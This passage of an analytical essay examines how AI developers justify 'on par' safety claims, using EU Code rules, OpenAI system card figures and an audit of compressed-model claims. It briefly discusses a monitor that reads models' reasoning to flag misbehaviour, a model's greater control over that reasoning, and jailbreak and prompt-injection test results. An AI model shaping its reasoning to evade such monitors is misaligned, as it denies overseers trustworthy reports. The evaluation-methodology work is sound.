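Under the first reading, two scores are equal if the gap could be due to chance. This is the difference test again, and a clearly more capable model will probably pass if the developer uses only 50 tasks. The second reading ignores chance, so the model can still pass by luck on a small benchmark. The third is a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 percentage points, and a small benchmark makes it harder to pass.

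Another, more literal reading is that the margin of error itself must be negligible. That would rule out small benchmarks, which fits poorly with the chapter's reference to "light-weight" ones. For a margin of error of 1 percentage point on the difference between two models that each solve about half the questions, the developer would need about 19,200 questions per model. If both models answered the same questions and got different outcomes on 12% of them, about 4,600 would be enough.

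Requiring all scores to be lower or equal encourages a loose reading of "negligible". If two models are truly equal, the new one will score higher on any given benchmark about half the time by chance. On ten independent benchmarks, it has only about a 0.1% chance of scoring level or lower on all of them. The requirement therefore needs some tolerance, and the chapter lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk. This is the closest equivalent of the margin *M*, but the chapter doesn't give it a number.

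OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol on four demanding biology tests. GPT-6 Sol scored higher on two, with 0.534 against 0.529 and 0.463 against 0.43, and lower on the other two. OpenAI was checking whether the model had reached a danger threshold, not applying the EU rule, and the model stayed below the threshold on all four. But a developer who wanted the EU status on these results would have to explain why increases of 0.005 and 0.033 were negligible, and the scores were published without uncertainty intervals.

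The result can also depend on how much computation the models use. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking challenges, the newer GPT-6 Sol succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when both produced similar amounts of text. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher best score, 30.3% against 22.1%, but produced far more text to reach it. A developer that compares only the best scores would therefore conclude that the newer model is less capable, even though it does better at equal budgets.

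Another of OpenAI's cyber tests, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded on one. Even if both succeeded on the same target, Tango's 95% interval for the difference would be about ±15 percentage points, so the equal scores can't rule out a large increase in capability. A developer using this benchmark to seek the EU status would need other evidence.

### How far the safety margin helps

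One clause in the chapter could prevent developers from exploiting small benchmarks. When they compare scores and look for known differences, they must add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for measurement error and missing information about the reference.

This margin works in the opposite direction from *M*. Widening *M* lets a worse model pass, while widening the safety margin makes passing harder. The developer can combine them as follows:

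observed increase in capability + safety margin < largest tolerable increase.

If the safety margin is 1.96 standard errors, this is the non-inferiority test. Suppose lower scores are safer, the new model scores 40% and the reference 41% on 100 questions, and the developer tolerates an increase of up to 5 pp. Without pairing, the safety margin is about 13.6 pp, so the data are consistent with an increase of up to 12.6 pp and the new model fails, even though it scored lower. With the same scores on about 515 questions, it would just pass.

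Read this way, the clause rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it sets no number for "sufficiently wide", so a developer could add 2 percentage points to a result with a chance error of 14 points and claim to have complied, though the AI Office would have grounds to object. The benchmarks must also meet the chapter's general standards for evaluations. The chapter's glossary lists large enough samples and measures of statistical power as ways to show that results are sound, but only as examples, and it doesn't include a test for parity.

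The clause would be much easier to enforce if it required developers to set the largest tolerable increase in advance and keep the whole confidence interval below it. The Commission would not need to set a single limit for all benchmarks, because an increase of 3 pp may matter a great deal on one and hardly at all on another. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code, could be a place to agree on such a method. The AI Office chairs it, and the Commission describes its purpose as helping signatories apply the Code consistently.

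### "On par" in OpenAI's system cards

Developers also make parity claims in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, the company compares the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking on difficult conversations modelled on real use. It concludes that the new model "generally performs on par" with the old one, with statistically significant improvements in two of the nine categories. The card gives the share of responses that were not unsafe. Subtracting those scores from 100% gives the rate of unsafe responses:

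| Category | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 9.1% | 16.9% | +7.8 |
| Hate | 2.1% | 5.7% | +3.6 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 6.7% | +2.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% | 3.4% | +2.5 |
| Harassment | 19.0% | 21.0% | +2.0 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 2.1% | 2.9% | +0.8 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% | 1.3% | −3.4 |
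| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 7.7% | 0.0% | −7.7 |

The unsafe rate rose in six categories, fell in two and stayed at zero in one. OpenAI doesn't report a margin, the number of conversations or confidence intervals for these results. With the 2 pp margin from the running example, the model could not pass a non-inferiority test on any of the first five categories, however many conversations OpenAI used, because the observed increase in each is at least 2 pp.

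The result for violence is hard to reconcile with "on par" whether or not it was statistically significant. A significant result would mean the new model was measurably worse. If the result wasn't significant, its 95% interval must have included zero. An ordinary interval extends equally far on either side of the estimate, which was 7.8 pp, so this one would also have reached at least 15.6 pp. The unsafe rate could then have risen from 9% to almost 25%. GPT-5.4 also scored worse than GPT-5.1 Thinking, two models earlier, which had an unsafe rate of 14.5%.

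Another test in the card provides better evidence for parity. The difficult conversations focus on cases that earlier models handled badly, so OpenAI also took conversations representative of real traffic and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final response to each. An automatic system then labelled the responses. The estimated rate of unsafe responses about violence rose from 108 to 133 per million, but the rate fell in eight of the 11 categories. Someone who set a margin based on harm might well accept 25 extra unsafe responses per million. OpenAI also draws a more careful conclusion from this test, that very significant increases in disallowed behaviour are unlikely. That could be a sound parity claim if OpenAI reported intervals and defined "very significant".

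Similar wording appears in cards for earlier and later models. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-5.2 models "generally perform on par with or better than" their GPT-5.1 counterparts. The table lists other examples, none with a stated margin.

| Comparison | OpenAI's wording | Statistical support in the accompanying text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex, avoiding destructive actions | "approximately on par" | None |
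| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, difficult conversations | "on par with or better than" | None |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna and their GPT-5.6 counterparts, difficult conversations | "perform comparably" | Two declines were not statistically significant |
| The same models, simulated mental health conversations | "perform comparably" | Differences were not statistically significant |

The last two treat non-significant results as support for comparability. OpenAI deserves credit for pointing out the categories in which the new models scored lower, which it could easily have left out. But without intervals, these results don't establish parity.

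OpenAI does publish intervals for some comparisons. In a test with fixed jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), GPT-6 Sol refused to help with 85.8% of high-risk biology attacks, with a 95% interval of 81.8% to 88.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Readers need intervals much more when the results are closer than this. The width of the interval suggests that the test had roughly 400 prompts. If two models each refused 90% of that many prompts, the unpaired 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +4 percentage points, which is too wide for a margin of 2 percentage points.

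Words such as "slightly" and "modest" can fairly describe a change in percentage points but hide a large relative change when failures are rare. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.4 "regressed slightly" on one set of prompt injection attacks, where its failure rate was 2.2%, more than five times GPT-5.2's rate of 0.4%. Among several "modest regressions", OpenAI counts GPT-6 Sol's result on a cybersecurity safety test based on real chats. Its failure rate was 4.3%, about two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 1.7%.

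One of OpenAI's comparisons has enough data to rule out an increase in flagged misbehaviour. OpenAI replayed 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Sol on 42 tasks and by GPT-5.6 Sol on 66, a ratio of 0.64. The 95% interval is about 0.43 to 0.94 if the monitor never flagged both models on the same task, and narrower if it did. On this measure, GPT-6 Sol passes a non-inferiority test with any ratio margin of 1 or more.

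The result still depends on the monitor detecting both models' misbehaviour equally well. The monitor looks for this in their written reasoning, and GPT-6 Sol has more control over that reasoning than its predecessor. In a separate test, GPT-6 Sol followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 23.2% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor at a similar length. There is no evidence that GPT-6 Sol used this control to hide anything in the coding tasks.

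### What published equivalence claims leave out

OpenAI is not unusual in omitting a margin. In Singh's audit of compressed language models, a typical claim was that the model showed "negligible degradation" or recovered over 99% of the original's accuracy. Singh set the audit's rules in advance and took 17 claims from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation, one of which turned out to be ineligible.

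None of the other 16 sources stated a margin in advance. None released results for individual questions on the tasks the claim was about, though three did so for other tasks. Five gave too little information for Singh to judge whether the evaluation was large enough. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and 16 claims are too few to estimate how common these gaps are across the field.

Medicine had similar problems. *Claims of Equivalence in Medical Research* (Greene, Concato and Feinstein, 2000) reviewed 88 studies that claimed two treatments were equivalent. About two thirds based the claim on a test that failed to find a difference, and fewer than a quarter had set a boundary and tested against it. This review is the fairest comparison with Singh's audit, because both started from published claims, regardless of method.

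Studies designed from the start to show parity did better at stating a margin but not at justifying it. Le Henanff, Giraudeau and colleagues (2006), in *Quality of Reporting of Noninferiority and Equivalence Randomized Trials*, examined 162 trial reports. About 96% stated the margin, but only about 20% justified it. If AI developers follow the same path, they will start stating margins fairly soon, but getting them to explain why a difference of that size is acceptable will be harder.

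Singh also shows how much a routine report can leave out. Two versions of the same model, one compressed with GPTQ and the other with AWQ, answered 1,000 school mathematics problems. They scored 74.28% and 73.70%, averaged over five runs of the compression, and many reports would give only these averages. But switching from GPTQ to AWQ turned 9.1% of answers from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to +1.3 pp, just beyond a 2 pp margin. The evaluation was also much too small, since it needed about 3,780 problems according to the corrected sample-size formula.

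The compression methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress the model. When Singh changed only the text in that sample, a different method scored better in five of eight comparisons. In a separate check, changing the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output raised the model's measured accuracy from 23% to 57% on the same output. A parity claim therefore has to specify the scoring method as well as the exact model versions.

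### A reporting list

Medical researchers responded to poor reporting with checklists. CONSORT is the standard one for randomised trials, and *Reporting of Noninferiority and Equivalence Randomized Trials* (Piaggio, Elbourne and colleagues, 2012) updated its extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials. Under the extension, researchers should, among other things, explain why they chose a non-inferiority design, show that the reference treatment resembles the one that worked in earlier trials, and state the margin and how they chose it. They should also calculate the sample size from that margin, say whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided, and interpret the result against the margin.

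Singh proposes a shorter standard for AI models, with five requirements:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report how many individual outcomes changed, as well as the net difference.
4. Compare the sample size with the number required.
5. Release the result for each item.

CONSORT covers the choice of reference and the reasons for the margin, which Singh's standard leaves out. Singh's standard adds the individual outcomes, which hospitals often can't release because of patient privacy. For AI developers, the concern is that publishing harmful prompts and answers could help attackers or let future models train on the test. They can avoid this by releasing only an anonymous number for each task and whether each model passed it. Anyone could then repeat the paired test, although checking the grading would still require trusted reviewers with access to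 the full records. The EU chapter requires developers to send the AI Office all relevant results, but only five random examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation unless the office asks for more.

A safety claim also needs direct evidence that the evaluation could have detected a difference, which neither list requires. The table combines the requirements and applies them to OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 Thinking is "approximately on par" with GPT-5.3-Codex at avoiding accidental destructive actions, such as overwriting a user's work.

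| What to report | What OpenAI reports for this claim |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is one-sided or two-sided | Not stated |
| Exact models, settings, tasks and outcome | The models and the general behaviour |
| Why the reference is suitable and safe enough | No reason given; the reference scored 0.88 |
| The margin, the reason for it and when the developer fixed it | No margin |
| The planned sample size and the assumptions behind it | Not stated |
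| The number of tasks and runs, and how failed runs count | Not stated |
| Both results, with an interval for the difference | Scores of 0.88 and 0.86, no interval |
| The number of tasks on which only one model failed, for each model | Not stated |
| Evidence that the test and grader can detect a difference | An older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 0.76 |
| Results on related harms | GPT-5.4 preserved users' work more often on a harder test (0.53 against 0.08) |
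| The result for each task | Not released |

The card gives more evidence than the empty rows suggest. The older model's much lower score is a rough control because it suggests that the evaluation can distinguish between models, if the evaluation is reasonably large. The harder test is also relevant because it covers long tasks in which an agent has to undo its own changes without damaging anyone else's. GPT-5.4 did much better on this test than its predecessors.

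The most important omission is the number of tasks. If the scores are shares of tasks, the failure rate rose from about 12% to 14%. With 100 tasks per model and no pairing, the 95% interval for the increase would run from −7.3 to +11.3 percentage points, which is too wide to support a parity claim. With 1,000 tasks per model, it would run from −0.9 to +4.9 points. Because the scores are rounded to two decimal places, the observed increase itself could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points.

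If OpenAI had run 1,000 tasks per model and set a margin of 5 percentage points beforehand, it could replace "approximately on par" with a claim readers can check: "GPT-5.4 Thinking failed on 14% of tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex on 12%, and the data rule out an increase of 5 percentage points or more." It would still have to explain why an increase of almost 5 points in accidental destruction would be acceptable. With a margin of 3 points and the same scores, it would need about 8,700 tasks per model without pairing.
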